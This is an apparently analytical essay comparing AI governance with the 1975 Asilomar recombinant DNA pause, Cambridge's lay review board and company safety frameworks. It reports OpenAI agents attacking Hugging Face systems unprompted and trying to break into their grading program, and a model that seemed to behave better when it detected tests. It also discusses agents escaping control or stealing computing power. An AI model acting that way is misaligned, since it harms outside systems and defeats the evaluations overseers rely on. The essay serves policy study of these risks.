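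Amodei's first reason is that AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because companies now use AI to build its successors. He thinks that process, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. His second reason is an incident in which a group of OpenAI agents, during a security test, attacked systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack those targets. Some sacrificed themselves for the group, and they tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, no better aligned, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

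By "pacing" he does not mean a halt to training. Companies would take the time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of its own staff, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
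- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Amodei compares the evaluators to government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

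He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when open letters first called for one. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone effectively, and he compares studying them for safety to studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The bioethics commission similarly warned that a halt might delay safeguards. But the extra time would not help much if companies spent it mostly on making products faster.

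In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei explains why he would not stop AI development altogether. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so asking only whether to build it misses most of what they can control. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. He now wants legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with general pacing and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people.

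This version of graded containment is stricter than a list of safety levels because it regulates the speed of each step as well as the precautions. It still assumes that developers will recognise when they should stop. If Amodei's forecast about the next group of agents is right, developers have less than a year to learn how to recognise that point.

### Who can loosen the rules

Builders who set their own thresholds can also loosen them, and Anthropic's log has examples. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its level 3 security standard, which no longer covered all sophisticated insiders. It first applied that level eight days later.

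The largest change is to Anthropic's promise to stop. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In version 3.4, it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model. The chief executive and one other officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, but the board and an independent trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on what competitors are doing.

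Defenders can answer that people who write rules for an unfamiliar technology should expect to revise them. NIH loosened its rules after Asilomar, and a company that could never change a threshold might set it too low to be useful or too high to have any effect. Revision can also make rules stricter. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, as Astra approached the critical threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

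The comparison with NIH helps Anthropic less than it first appears to, because NIH acted on evidence of a smaller hazard. Anthropic withdrew its promise because competitors might not stop, while it was finding dangerous abilities harder to rule out, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

A second reply is that outsiders can watch the builders. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, shares a full version with at least 200 employees and has begun working with embedded evaluators. But it must obtain an outside review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information that matters to the assessment, or when the trust asks for one. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar David Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison with banking because bank supervisors get their influence from the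 government's power to impose serious penalties, which evaluators working inside a company by its consent do not have.

The fear of losing a race is harder to dismiss. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri argues that dropping safety rules to get ahead does not make a country more secure. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two in 13 months, so any lead gained this way would soon disappear. His evidence weakens the case for racing, but it also supports Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, because a company that stopped could lose its position just as quickly. Rules that applied to every developer would deal with both problems.

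Voluntary thresholds may be most useful as drafts of such rules. NIH built its guidelines on the Asilomar principles, and GovAI traces parts of California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act to company frameworks like Anthropic's. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI now asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release. Anthropic goes further in version 3.4 of its framework, saying it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

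## The case for taking the decision out of the builders' hands

Anthropic's proposal would let third parties judge whether a developer's case for safety is good enough, but the developer would still decide what to build. Critics of self-governance object to leaving that decision with developers because people who expect to gain from a technology tend to ask how to pursue it safely only after they have decided to pursue it. These critics see Asilomar as a warning, though admirers still cite it as a model of responsible science.

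This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Berg noticed that scientists readily saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Robert Pollack, the biologist whose objections led Berg to postpone an experiment with a tumour virus in 1971, thought he was free to worry only because he did not need the technique himself. Otherwise, he said, "a shade comes over your eyes". *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study of the meeting's lessons for people working on AI safety, reports both remarks and draws much of its evidence from Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), a history of the controversy.

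### How the organisers controlled the question

Berg chose the final guest list himself. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counts about 90 Americans and 60 scientists from 12 other countries among those invited, all leading molecular biologists. Krimsky points out that few guests came from the health sciences and none represented environmental interests. He thinks the organisers feared that a broader meeting would take the issues out of their control.

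David Baltimore, another of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and the use of the new techniques in weapons. He thought the values and politics involved would obscure the technical discussion. Many scientists also believed that the Biological Weapons Convention had largely dealt with weapons, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025). They were wrong, because Soviet scientists used recombinant DNA to engineer weapons, which became known after the Soviet Union fell. By contrast, the laboratory accidents that the conference focused on have never caused a known public health hazard.

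The critics' best evidence is Baltimore's instruction to leave military uses out of the discussion at Asilomar. It suggests that the experts concentrated on the risks they knew how to manage and left out a more serious one. But a debate there would probably not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme, and one of the conference's working groups called for a treaty against military uses despite the instruction.

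On the third morning, participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People, signed by the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith among others. The signatories doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own, and asked participants to continue the moratorium until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

The organisers also hoped to avoid a vote by presenting the final statement as their own. One of them later admitted, "we thought we would be voted down". On the last morning, participants pressed for votes. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement, and only four or five people opposed it. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. The organisers kept editing the statement afterwards,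 and the biologist Robert Sinsheimer thought the published version differed in several significant ways from the draft he had voted on.

One working group had written a long report on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Its members felt that the organisers had ignored much of their work, and their chairman asked for the report to appear in full. The organisers refused because readers might take it for a minority report. Krimsky links this refusal to Baltimore's warning that outsiders would take over if the scientists could not agree.

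This evidence shows that the organisers managed the meeting tightly, but not that they wrote lenient rules to suit their profession. Much of the opposition came from scientists who wanted fewer restrictions. James Watson called for ending the pause without adopting the detailed limits that the plasmid group had proposed, and a member of that group complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microbes. If participants had voted on every clause, they might have weakened the rules.

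The evidence better supports a narrower charge, that nobody outside the profession could change the question being asked. Senator Edward Kennedy made this objection in 1975 (quoted in Stilgoe, 2023). He called the scientists' effort commendable but inadequate because the issues went far beyond their technical competence, and said they were "making public policy" and "making it in private."

Sixteen journalists attended the meeting on condition that they publish nothing until it ended, and a few lawyers came too. On the last evening one of the lawyers, Roger Dworkin, explained that scientists and their institutions could be legally liable if an experiment hurt someone. Berg believed this session changed the outcome, because people who had been inclined to carry on as before now accepted that they needed rules. If he was right, hearing from outsiders for one evening led to stricter rules, which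 is a good reason to have invited more of them.

### The Cambridge review board

Critics of expert control must also show that lay people can make such decisions competently. Their main evidence comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT. On 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a public hearing on recombinant DNA. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he told the audience, as Aidinoff and Kaiser recount in *We've Been Here Before*.

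After a second hearing, the city council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the moratorium covered experiments that NIH assigned to P3 or P4 laboratories, the two most secure of four types. The council later extended the moratorium to six months.

In August the city manager appointed nine residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a doctor, a public health nurse and a former city councillor, but no research scientists. The Harvard Crimson reported that he gave them two months to advise the council on whether the research might harm the city's residents.

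The board took about five months. It met in public twice a week through the autumn, and Harvard and MIT researchers explained their experiments to people with no training in the field. On other evenings it held debates between supporters of competing safety rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* puts the total at 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

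The board wanted to add a five-person city committee to oversee the work, with regular laboratory inspections. The National Library of Medicine notes that Cambridge also required laboratory technicians to sit on each institution's biohazard committee and workers to have safety training. When the council met in February, Vellucci proposed a complete ban. After it failed, he joined the other eight councillors in approving the board's recommendations, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

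George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard biologists who disagreed about the research, both told The Harvard Crimson that the panel had impressed them. Praise from the one who had just lost the argument is the stronger evidence that the process was fair.

Cambridge later became a large centre of biotechnology, nicknamed "Genetown". Aidinoff and Kaiser give the ordinance some of the credit because it set clear rules and helped build public trust. They may be right, but companies had an obvious reason to settle near Harvard and MIT whatever the council did. The case is better evidence against the prediction that lay control would drive research and investment away. The direct effect on research was a delay of a little over half a year for the restricted experiments.

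Nine residents spent 100 hours reaching nearly the same answer as NIH, but they were free to reach a different one. The council could have banned the work, so the scientists had to persuade people who had no stake in it. The ordinance also applied to everyone in Cambridge, including private companies. NIH could enforce its guidelines only on institutions it funded, and private companies followed them voluntarily.

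However, the board considered only whether research in secure laboratories might harm residents. Its instructions did not cover the ethical questions that Baltimore had excluded. Cambridge is therefore good evidence that lay people can judge whether an experiment is safe enough to allow, but weaker evidence of how they would decide whether a whole class of organism or AI system should exist.

### When outsiders lack the power to decide

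Residents of several other American cities, including Ann Arbor, Princeton and San Diego, debated local rules. State and federal bills were less successful. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) reports that New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977, but the governor vetoed it after biologists lobbied him. Kennedy sponsored a bill to create a federal commission like the one that regulated atomic energy, but the House of Representatives never passed it.

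Berg later gave a cynical explanation for why Congress lost interest in banning the research. He thought the first stock offering by Genentech, an early biotechnology company, was decisive because it showed how much money the work could make. His account leaves out other causes, such as rivalry between House committee chairmen and growing evidence that the research was safe. But if he was even partly right, the public has its best chance to refuse a technology before companies depend on it for revenue. Companies that develop AI agents already depend on them for revenue.

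In March 2012 more than a hundred civil society groups, including Friends of the Earth, repeated a call, made after the bioethics commission's 2010 report, for a moratorium on synthetic biology. They wanted governments to assess the consequences first, with full public participation, and to write binding rules. Their proposal was broader than the Cambridge ordinance because it covered social and economic effects as well as safety. But no council had promised to act on their advice, and the American government did not impose the moratorium.

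### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, entrepreneurs and other invited guests to the same conference centre in California. They agreed on 23 voluntary principles covering research, ethics and long-term issues. Thousands of people and organisations have since signed them. The principles include beneficial AI, cooperation between researchers and policymakers, and planning that matches the scale of the changes advanced AI might bring.

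Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that this meeting copied the worst features of the first Asilomar. The public could read the results but had no part in setting the agenda. The meeting did not include prominent critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, or perspectives from groups that existing AI systems often harm. Blue and Hogan also find many of the principles vague. For example, one principle is that researchers and policymakers should have "healthy" exchanges, although policymakers may sometimes need to oppose what researchers want.

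The principles open with the statement that, if people follow them, AI's "continued development" will offer amazing opportunities. That wording presupposes that development should continue. The biologists of 1975 at least met during a pause, and they advised against a few experiments altogether.

Blue and Hogan also think the comparison is worse for AI because publicly funded scientists led the first Asilomar, while many people behind the second had money invested in the technology. Berg warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it is too late for researchers and the public to work out together how to regulate it, so by his standard AI companies cannot simply repeat what he did at Asilomar.

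Later events have weakened some of their criticism. Blue and Hogan accuse the institute of promoting longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a leading moral priority, and of using speculative dangers to distract from present harms. OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face's systems without instructions, so the danger of agents escaping control is no longer limited to the distant future. The institute has also changed its position on public consent. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence makes strong public support a condition for going ahead, which the 2017 principles did not.

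People can worry both about who decides and about dangerous AI. Margaret Mitchell, who led the paper against fully autonomous agents, joined Gebru and Bender in criticising the institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. They objected that the letter's exaggerated language about powerful digital minds drew attention away from the companies responsible. Stilgoe considers the 2017 meeting more inclusive than its predecessor, but he finds the 2017 principles weak and thinks they have done little to change the technology.

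Aidinoff and Kaiser draw a more practical lesson from Cambridge, that people outside the research community should help oversee AI, with regular reviews as the technology and its uses change. They use the polygraph to show what can happen without such oversight. American judges began rejecting lie-detector evidence in the 1920s, but nobody had comparable control over the polygraph's use outside the courts. By 1983, employers outside the federal government accounted for more than a million tests a year. Similarly, a rule that kept AI agents out of hospitals could still let them spread through banks and schools.

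The history of American nuclear research shows a risk in simply handing the decision to the state. After the Second World War, the government took control of the research and classified whole categories of information by default. Officials used that secrecy against scientists who criticised policy, and often denied the scientists' lawyers access to the evidence. An AI agency that worked in secret could reduce companies' power without increasing the public's.

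### Whether the question can stay technical

Berg and Baltimore answered their critics by arguing that Asilomar succeeded because it kept to questions of technical safety. The participants knew enough about bacteria and laboratories to reach agreement in four days. Scientists later held similar meetings on embryonic stem cells, but Berg recalled that people talked past one another about when life begins. Baltimore added that the organisers knew about the moral questions in 1975 but felt unqualified to answer them for everyone else.

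Many of the original participants accepted this explanation when they returned to Asilomar in 2000 to discuss its legacy. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) describes a consensus that the first meeting had worked only because the organisers deliberately limited it to safety. But by then the participants doubted the model still suited biotechnology. Commercial interests had grown, and Blue and Hogan note that public disputes over genetically modified food had shown that assurances about containment were not enough.

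The fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 showed the drawback of a wider agenda. It covered biological weapons, AI and the release of engineered organisms, and it ended without a joint statement. Over the next three months participants wrote 27 appeals, each of which needed support from only a tenth of those attending. Rice University presents them as material for further discussion. The appeals cover far more than the 1975 statement, but NIH could not have turned them into laboratory rules within a year, as it did with that statement.

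So Berg and Baltimore were probably right about why their meeting produced an agreement, but their reply is less convincing as a defence of what happened next. Leaving moral questions to the rest of society was reasonable only if society had a chance to answer them before the work resumed. The scientists ended their pause in 1975, 16 months before Cambridge held its first hearing.

For AI, the answer depends on how much a decision covers. Deciding whether to give a coding agent on a sealed machine one more tool is close to the kind of question Asilomar handled well, because engineers can test the agent and estimate what might go wrong. People deciding whether anyone should create fully autonomous agents also need technical estimates of how often such agents would escape control and how much damage they could do, but those estimates would not settle the question.

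Suppose evaluators agreed that an agent with open access to the internet had a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a billion dollars of damage. The expected loss would be a million dollars a year. If the agent earned its owner five million a year, the expected benefit of running it would exceed the expected loss. But the owner would collect the earnings while strangers bore most of the risk, and no test of the agent could show whether that was fair. People might also object to even perfectly safe agents because of their effect on jobs.

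One document in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) distinguishes risks to researchers from risks to the wider public, and says that "those at risk must be involved in making the choice". Under this rule, a company could make its own decisions about an agent that could harm only its own files, but it would need wider consent for one that could act on other people's systems, and could not treat that decision as purely technical.

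A poll the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement suggests that most Americans would not leave the decision to companies. But the question was about superintelligence, not agents, and respondents answered without hearing evidence from either side. In Cambridge, a council that had split five to four over a temporary halt voted unanimously after the board had studied the issue. A similar panel on AI might become more permissive or more cautious as it learned more.

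A citizens' assembly would be a more representative version of the Cambridge board. Organisers choose its members by lot, and the members hear from experts before making recommendations. Technical evaluators could estimate the hazards, and the assembly could advise on which risks were acceptable and whether the benefits justified them. The assembly would need a government willing to act on its advice. Cambridge could enforce its decision because the laboratories were inside the city, but a council that banned fully autonomous agents today could not stop one on a server in another country from reaching its residents.

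## The case that the biological comparison misleads

Supporters of refusal, containment and public control all treat the biologists' experience as a guide to AI. Some critics reply that the biologists panicked over nothing, and see their precautions mainly as a warning against overreacting. Others think the biologists had an easy problem, and that rules made for microbes will give people false confidence about software. Both could be right, since AI agents might be less dangerous than people fear and still be harder to control than bacteria.

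### What the biologists got wrong

James Watson signed the 1974 letter that began the pause on recombinant DNA work and soon regretted it. In 1977 he called the affair "hopelessly overblown" and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s, according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Distillations magazine's history of the controversy.

The evidence since then has favoured Watson. In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter, never published, reporting that more than 250 studies had found no sign of harm to people or the environment. By January 1980 NIH had moved nearly all experiments to its lowest level of concern. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that millions of experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health. Both had helped organise Asilomar, yet they accepted that the scientists who had seen no risk were right. Grace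 judges the dangers the conference set out to avert "close to non-existent".

Biologists can now explain much of this. Microbes in nature exchange DNA across species, so the laboratory technique was less new than it seemed in 1975. Most changes to a wild organism also make it less able to survive. Berg first planned to make a hybrid of a tumour virus and a gut bacterium. The geneticist George Church told Grace that this hybrid probably would not have survived in the wild, even if it had caused disease.

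Experts still dispute whether the scientists of 1975 should have known that they were overestimating the risks of recombinant DNA. Berg said many of his colleagues thought they should have. Researchers had already worked with mutant microbes and found them unusually feeble, and during the controversy the microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that natural selection would work against the new organisms. Berg himself thought his group had overestimated the risks, but that caution was sensible because they had no data. Grace leaves the question open because she found no strong evidence that disaster was narrowly avoided and no strong argument for safety that people should have seen in advance. NIH sponsored a few experiments to measure the risk, but they left some central questions unresolved, and much of the reassurance came from years of work without incident.

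This history supports a serious objection to AI warnings. Leading experts thought hard about a hazard they could not measure, overestimated it, and held back their own research as a result. AI researchers who predict catastrophe cannot yet measure the hazard either, and they may be making the same mistake.

### Judging a precaution by its result

But a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never appears, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns. It is worth taking when it prevents more expected harm than it costs:

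chance of disaster × size of the loss × share of the risk removed > cost of the precaution

Suppose, with invented numbers, that biologists in 1975 saw a one in 200 chance that their research would cause an epidemic costing $100 billion. The expected loss would be $500 million. Rules that halved the risk would save $250 million on average, so they would be worth adopting at a cost of $100 million. Yet even without the rules, the research would have had a 199 in 200 chance of harming nobody.

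A harmless outcome would not show that the estimate was wrong either. Someone who put the chance of disaster at one in 200 was 99.5% confident that nothing would happen, so the result barely distinguishes them from someone who saw no risk. Berg recalled that most of his committee thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but that nobody would have put the risk at zero.

To show that the pause was a mistake, a critic would have to argue that it cost too much or that the estimates were unreasonable given what people knew in 1974. If the invented chance of disaster had been one in 2,000, the same rules would have saved only $25 million, less than they cost. Supporters of precaution therefore need some evidence for their numbers. Otherwise, they could justify any rule by imagining a large enough disaster.

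The good safety record also comes mostly from ordinary experiments. Berg made an exception for cloning what he called "really nasty things", which required special facilities. Researchers later added a gene for an immune-system protein to mousepox virus. Church says they expected a milder virus but got a more dangerous one. Still, precautions cannot explain most of the record, because it stayed good after NIH relaxed its rules.

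The facts that made recombinant DNA safe offer little reassurance about AI agents. Microbes had exchanged genes long before biologists began transferring them, but AI agents have no comparable history. Engineered bacteria were usually weaker than wild ones, whereas developers train agents to be more capable and persistent. An escaped agent's one weakness would be its need for computing power, which somebody has to pay for. That might stop a mediocre agent, but a more capable one could steal the computing power it needed.

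### Two more recent arguments for calm

Gain-of-function research offers a more recent comparison. In *Regulate or die!*, the historian Mark Honigsbaum (2026) asks whether warnings about AI echo the fears about that research, and whether both are overblown. He was responding to Amodei's call for pacing, which described five cases of researchers using Claude to modify viruses. One set of experiments aimed to make a dangerous bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals.

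Several biologists were unimpressed. Kristian Andersen, a virologist, said that many of the examples were basic research with frightening names, and objected to an AI company being able to shut down such work on its own judgment. Angela Rasmussen, another virologist, accused people in AI of promoting imaginary bioweapons to avoid scrutiny of their own products. Honigsbaum says he is in no position to judge the prophecies of doom. He points out that a design for a virus is useless without a secure laboratory and people willing to do dangerous experiments, but adds that the absence of a disaster so far does not rule out a future one.

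The need for a laboratory is a good reason for calm about viruses that AI designs, but it is much less relevant to agents that do their damage on computers, because a program that can plan a cyberattack may also be able to carry it out. OpenAI's agents needed no laboratory to attack Hugging Face. Gain-of-function research is also a poor example of a false alarm, because people still disagree about whether the COVID-19 pandemic began in a laboratory. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* criticises scientists for keeping the debate about this research among themselves until the pandemic.

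Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason to expect gradual change. They think AI will keep improving quickly and will transform society, but that slower adaptation by people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. Like METR, they find agents much weaker at open-ended work. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

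If AI agents are adopted slowly, governments may have time to watch them at work and correct the rules, which favours building agents in steps over refusing to build them. But slow adoption limits only the harm from agents that institutions choose to adopt. A hospital might take five years to approve an AI agent for its wards, and another agent could attack the hospital's network during that time.

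Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences beyond aligning models and keeping them from people who would misuse them. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences. If capable models do remain widely available, biologists' methods of control may be too weak for AI.

### How AI agents differ from organisms

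The rules that followed Asilomar applied to living material in a known laboratory, handled by people who wanted to keep it there. Critics who think AI is harder to control say that almost none of the conditions that made those rules workable hold for AI agents. They consider it dangerous to cite Asilomar because doing so encourages people to trust precautions that will fail. However, some of the differences do not make AI harder to control.

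The most obvious difference is in copying. Bacteria multiply without help, but a thief needs some skill to keep a dangerous strain alive. Anyone who obtains an AI model's weights can copy them perfectly at almost no cost, so a single theft could supply any number of people. This makes a containment failure more serious for AI. Easy copying also helps with repairs, since a developer who fixes a fault can install the new version everywhere the company runs the model, though not on other people's machines.

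AI developers also have no physical sample to guard. *AI biorisk a dose of reality* argues that dangerous biology depends on specialised supply chains, which are easier to control than software. That difference weakens any rule about who may possess an AI model. But the chips for a large training run are much harder to hide than a vial in a freezer, so governments may find such runs easier to regulate than small biological experiments. The contrast with biology is shrinking. A design for a virus is as easy to copy as any other file, and Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* (2026) that research on AI-designed biology is outpacing regulation.

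Unlike a bacterium, an AI model might behave better because it has noticed that it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra, for example, often seemed to detect simulations. This is the most damaging difference for graded containment, because developers will underestimate the hazard of a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Engineers do have one advantage over biologists, which is that they can return an agent to exactly the same starting point and repeat a test thousands of times with small changes. Repetition may expose inconsistent behaviour, but it cannot prove that the agent ever mistook the test for real use.

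It is harder to persuade people to stop work that has large commercial value, as Berg thought Genentech's stock offering had shown. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that an agreement like Asilomar's would be harder to reach now, partly because of commercial pressure and competition. But money can also pay for safety. Grace found that companies followed NIH's guidelines more rigorously than most academic institutions did. Companies had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend. The profits from AI agents therefore weaken the case for relying on companies to refuse a product more than they weaken the case for making companies pay for precautions.

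People already use AI agents, and withdrawing them becomes more disruptive with every month of use. But that use also produces evidence. In 1975, biologists had almost no data about the organisms that worried them, whereas AI developers can study real failures, including some that nobody predicted. This evidence is most useful for writing rules about similar agents and may be misleading about much more capable ones.

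Software can also be easier to control than organisms. Nobody can roll back the release of an organism into the wild, as The Connected Ideas Project points out in an essay on AI and biology. A company can log what its agents do, patch their faults and switch them off, but only while it controls the computers they run on. The closest equivalent to releasing an organism is letting an agent run where nobody can stop it, which could happen if someone publishes the model's weights or the agent escapes. An agent may therefore be safer than a microbe until that happens, but it may then be just as hard to recall.

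### Whether an agent resembles an organism

Some of these comparisons assume that an AI agent is roughly like a living thing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) and compare AI to electricity and the internet. They object to both utopian and dystopian accounts that treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

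Hossaini (2025), an engineering researcher at King's College London, agrees in *Modelling the Threat from AI* that today's AI systems are unlike organisms but thinks future machines could resemble them. He borrows a definition of agency from systems biology, under which an autonomous agent produces what it needs to maintain itself, reproduces, and captures energy from its surroundings to do so. A bacterium meets this definition, but a virus does not, because it is inert outside a cell. Current AI agents do not meet it either, since they pursue goals that people give them and run on electricity that people supply.

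This definition leaves out intelligence, which Hossaini thinks people worry about too much. Evolution produced bacteria and slime moulds long before it produced anything intelligent. In a 1998 experiment, a crude robot with a simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, and its limited vision and memory made the task easier. Hossaini argues that if such a machine could also build its own replacements, it could spread like zebra mussels, an invasive species that does great damage without intelligence.

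He therefore wants engineering standards to limit machines that harvest energy directly from their environment. He also proposes energy audits of digital systems, to look for unexplained patterns that might reveal a self-sustaining program, and methods from epidemiology to contain any such program. He writes that some of these machines, like some bioweapons, may be too dangerous to pursue. A ban on those would be narrow, and it would disrupt little work for now because he describes the research as obscure.

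The definition is a poor test of whether an AI agent is dangerous, though it is useful for identifying why engineered microbes were frightening, since they could multiply without help. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without harvesting energy or reproducing in the biological sense. An agent could also keep itself running by renting or stealing computing power, and someone auditing energy use might mistake this for ordinary use. If Bengio and colleagues are right about why agents would resist shutdown, a goal does not have to originate in the agent to make it try to preserve itself.

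A better test for AI would be whether an agent can copy itself, obtain the resources to keep running and avoid being switched off. An agent that could do all three would resemble an organism in the ways that matter for containment. Most AI products on sale are much closer to ordinary software.

### When an analogy supports a policy

A resemblance is not enough to decide what to do. Honigsbaum uses the gain-of-function debate to ask whether fears about AI are exaggerated, while the Washington Examiner opinion article *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) uses it to argue for stronger regulation.

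Grace looks for lessons in features of the Asilomar case that are likely to recur in later cases. Her approach suggests a stricter rule for policy, under which an analogy supports a policy only if we can identify what made the policy work in the original case, show that the new case shares it, and find no new difference that would make the policy fail. The same rule applies to arguments for doing nothing, so the safety record of recombinant DNA is not a reason to expect AI agents to be safe.

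Other lessons apply in part. Berg and Singer recommend that regulators in other fields start with guidelines and change them as knowledge grows, so that they neither wait for visible damage nor keep strict rules after a risk has proved minimal. This worked for recombinant DNA because experience gave biologists reliable information about the hazard. It could work for an AI agent whose behaviour in tests matches its behaviour in use, but relaxing the rules for an agent that can recognise a test would be reckless.

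How well the comparison fits can change as the technology does. In 2015 Grace thought the biggest difference between AI and recombinant DNA was timing, because the biologists faced immediate risks while most AI safety work concerned dangers at least 15 years away. Eleven years later, AI agents have attacked real companies without being instructed to, and that difference has largely disappeared.

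## Why the recombinant DNA pause held, and whether an AI pause could

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists around the world to stop certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, every laboratory did. No law, inspectors or penalties backed the request. Anyone who wants AI developers to slow down together would also have to rely mainly on persuasion for now, so the reasons persuasion worked in 1974 are relevant.

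### From one experiment to a moratorium

The pause grew out of an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned in 1971. He wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz also wanted to know whether the virus's DNA would multiply inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

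Mertz described the plan that June at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, who taught there, phoned Berg to object that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and settle in people's intestines. Berg was annoyed and argued back. But most of the colleagues he consulted also disliked the plan, and by the autumn he had postponed putting the hybrid DNA into bacteria. His team still joined the two kinds of DNA in 1972, so he held back only the part that worried people.

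The technique became easy that year because researchers found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA so that it has "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Joining DNA from two species had previously taken many enzymes and a lot of skill, but Berg told Grace that after the discovery it could have been a high-school experiment.

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a Gordon conference, one of a series of informal research meetings in New England, that an enzyme could combine two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Two of his listeners asked for a discussion of the hazards. After only about half an hour of discussion on the last morning, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, in a letter, to study the hazards. A smaller majority voted to make the letter public, and *Science* printed it that September.

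The Academy put Berg in charge, and on 17 April 1974 he and six colleagues met for a day at MIT. Norton Zinder said there that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments. Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator, heard the next day that no plasmid specialist had taken part. He feared that the group would single out his field for restrictions, and threatened to write his own letter until Berg asked him to sign theirs. According to Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975, Boyer and two Stanford colleagues also signed. The eleven signatories therefore included some of the people best able to do the experiments they were asking everyone to stop.

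They announced the moratorium on 18 July 1974. It covered two kinds of experiment:

- making new plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to an antibiotic, or the ability to produce a toxin, where those bacteria did not already have it;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

The signatories asked colleagues to "carefully weigh" a third kind of experiment, which joined animal DNA to plasmids or bacterial viruses, but did not ask them to stop. They kept the list of deferred experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it. The halt would last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. The signatories asked NIH for an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

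The pause ended at that meeting, Asilomar, on 27 February 1975, a little over seven months after it began. Sydney Brenner, a British-based biologist on the organising committee, asked for a vote on whether work should proceed with appropriate safeguards, and the participants overwhelmingly voted yes. NIH's new advisory committee met the next day and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

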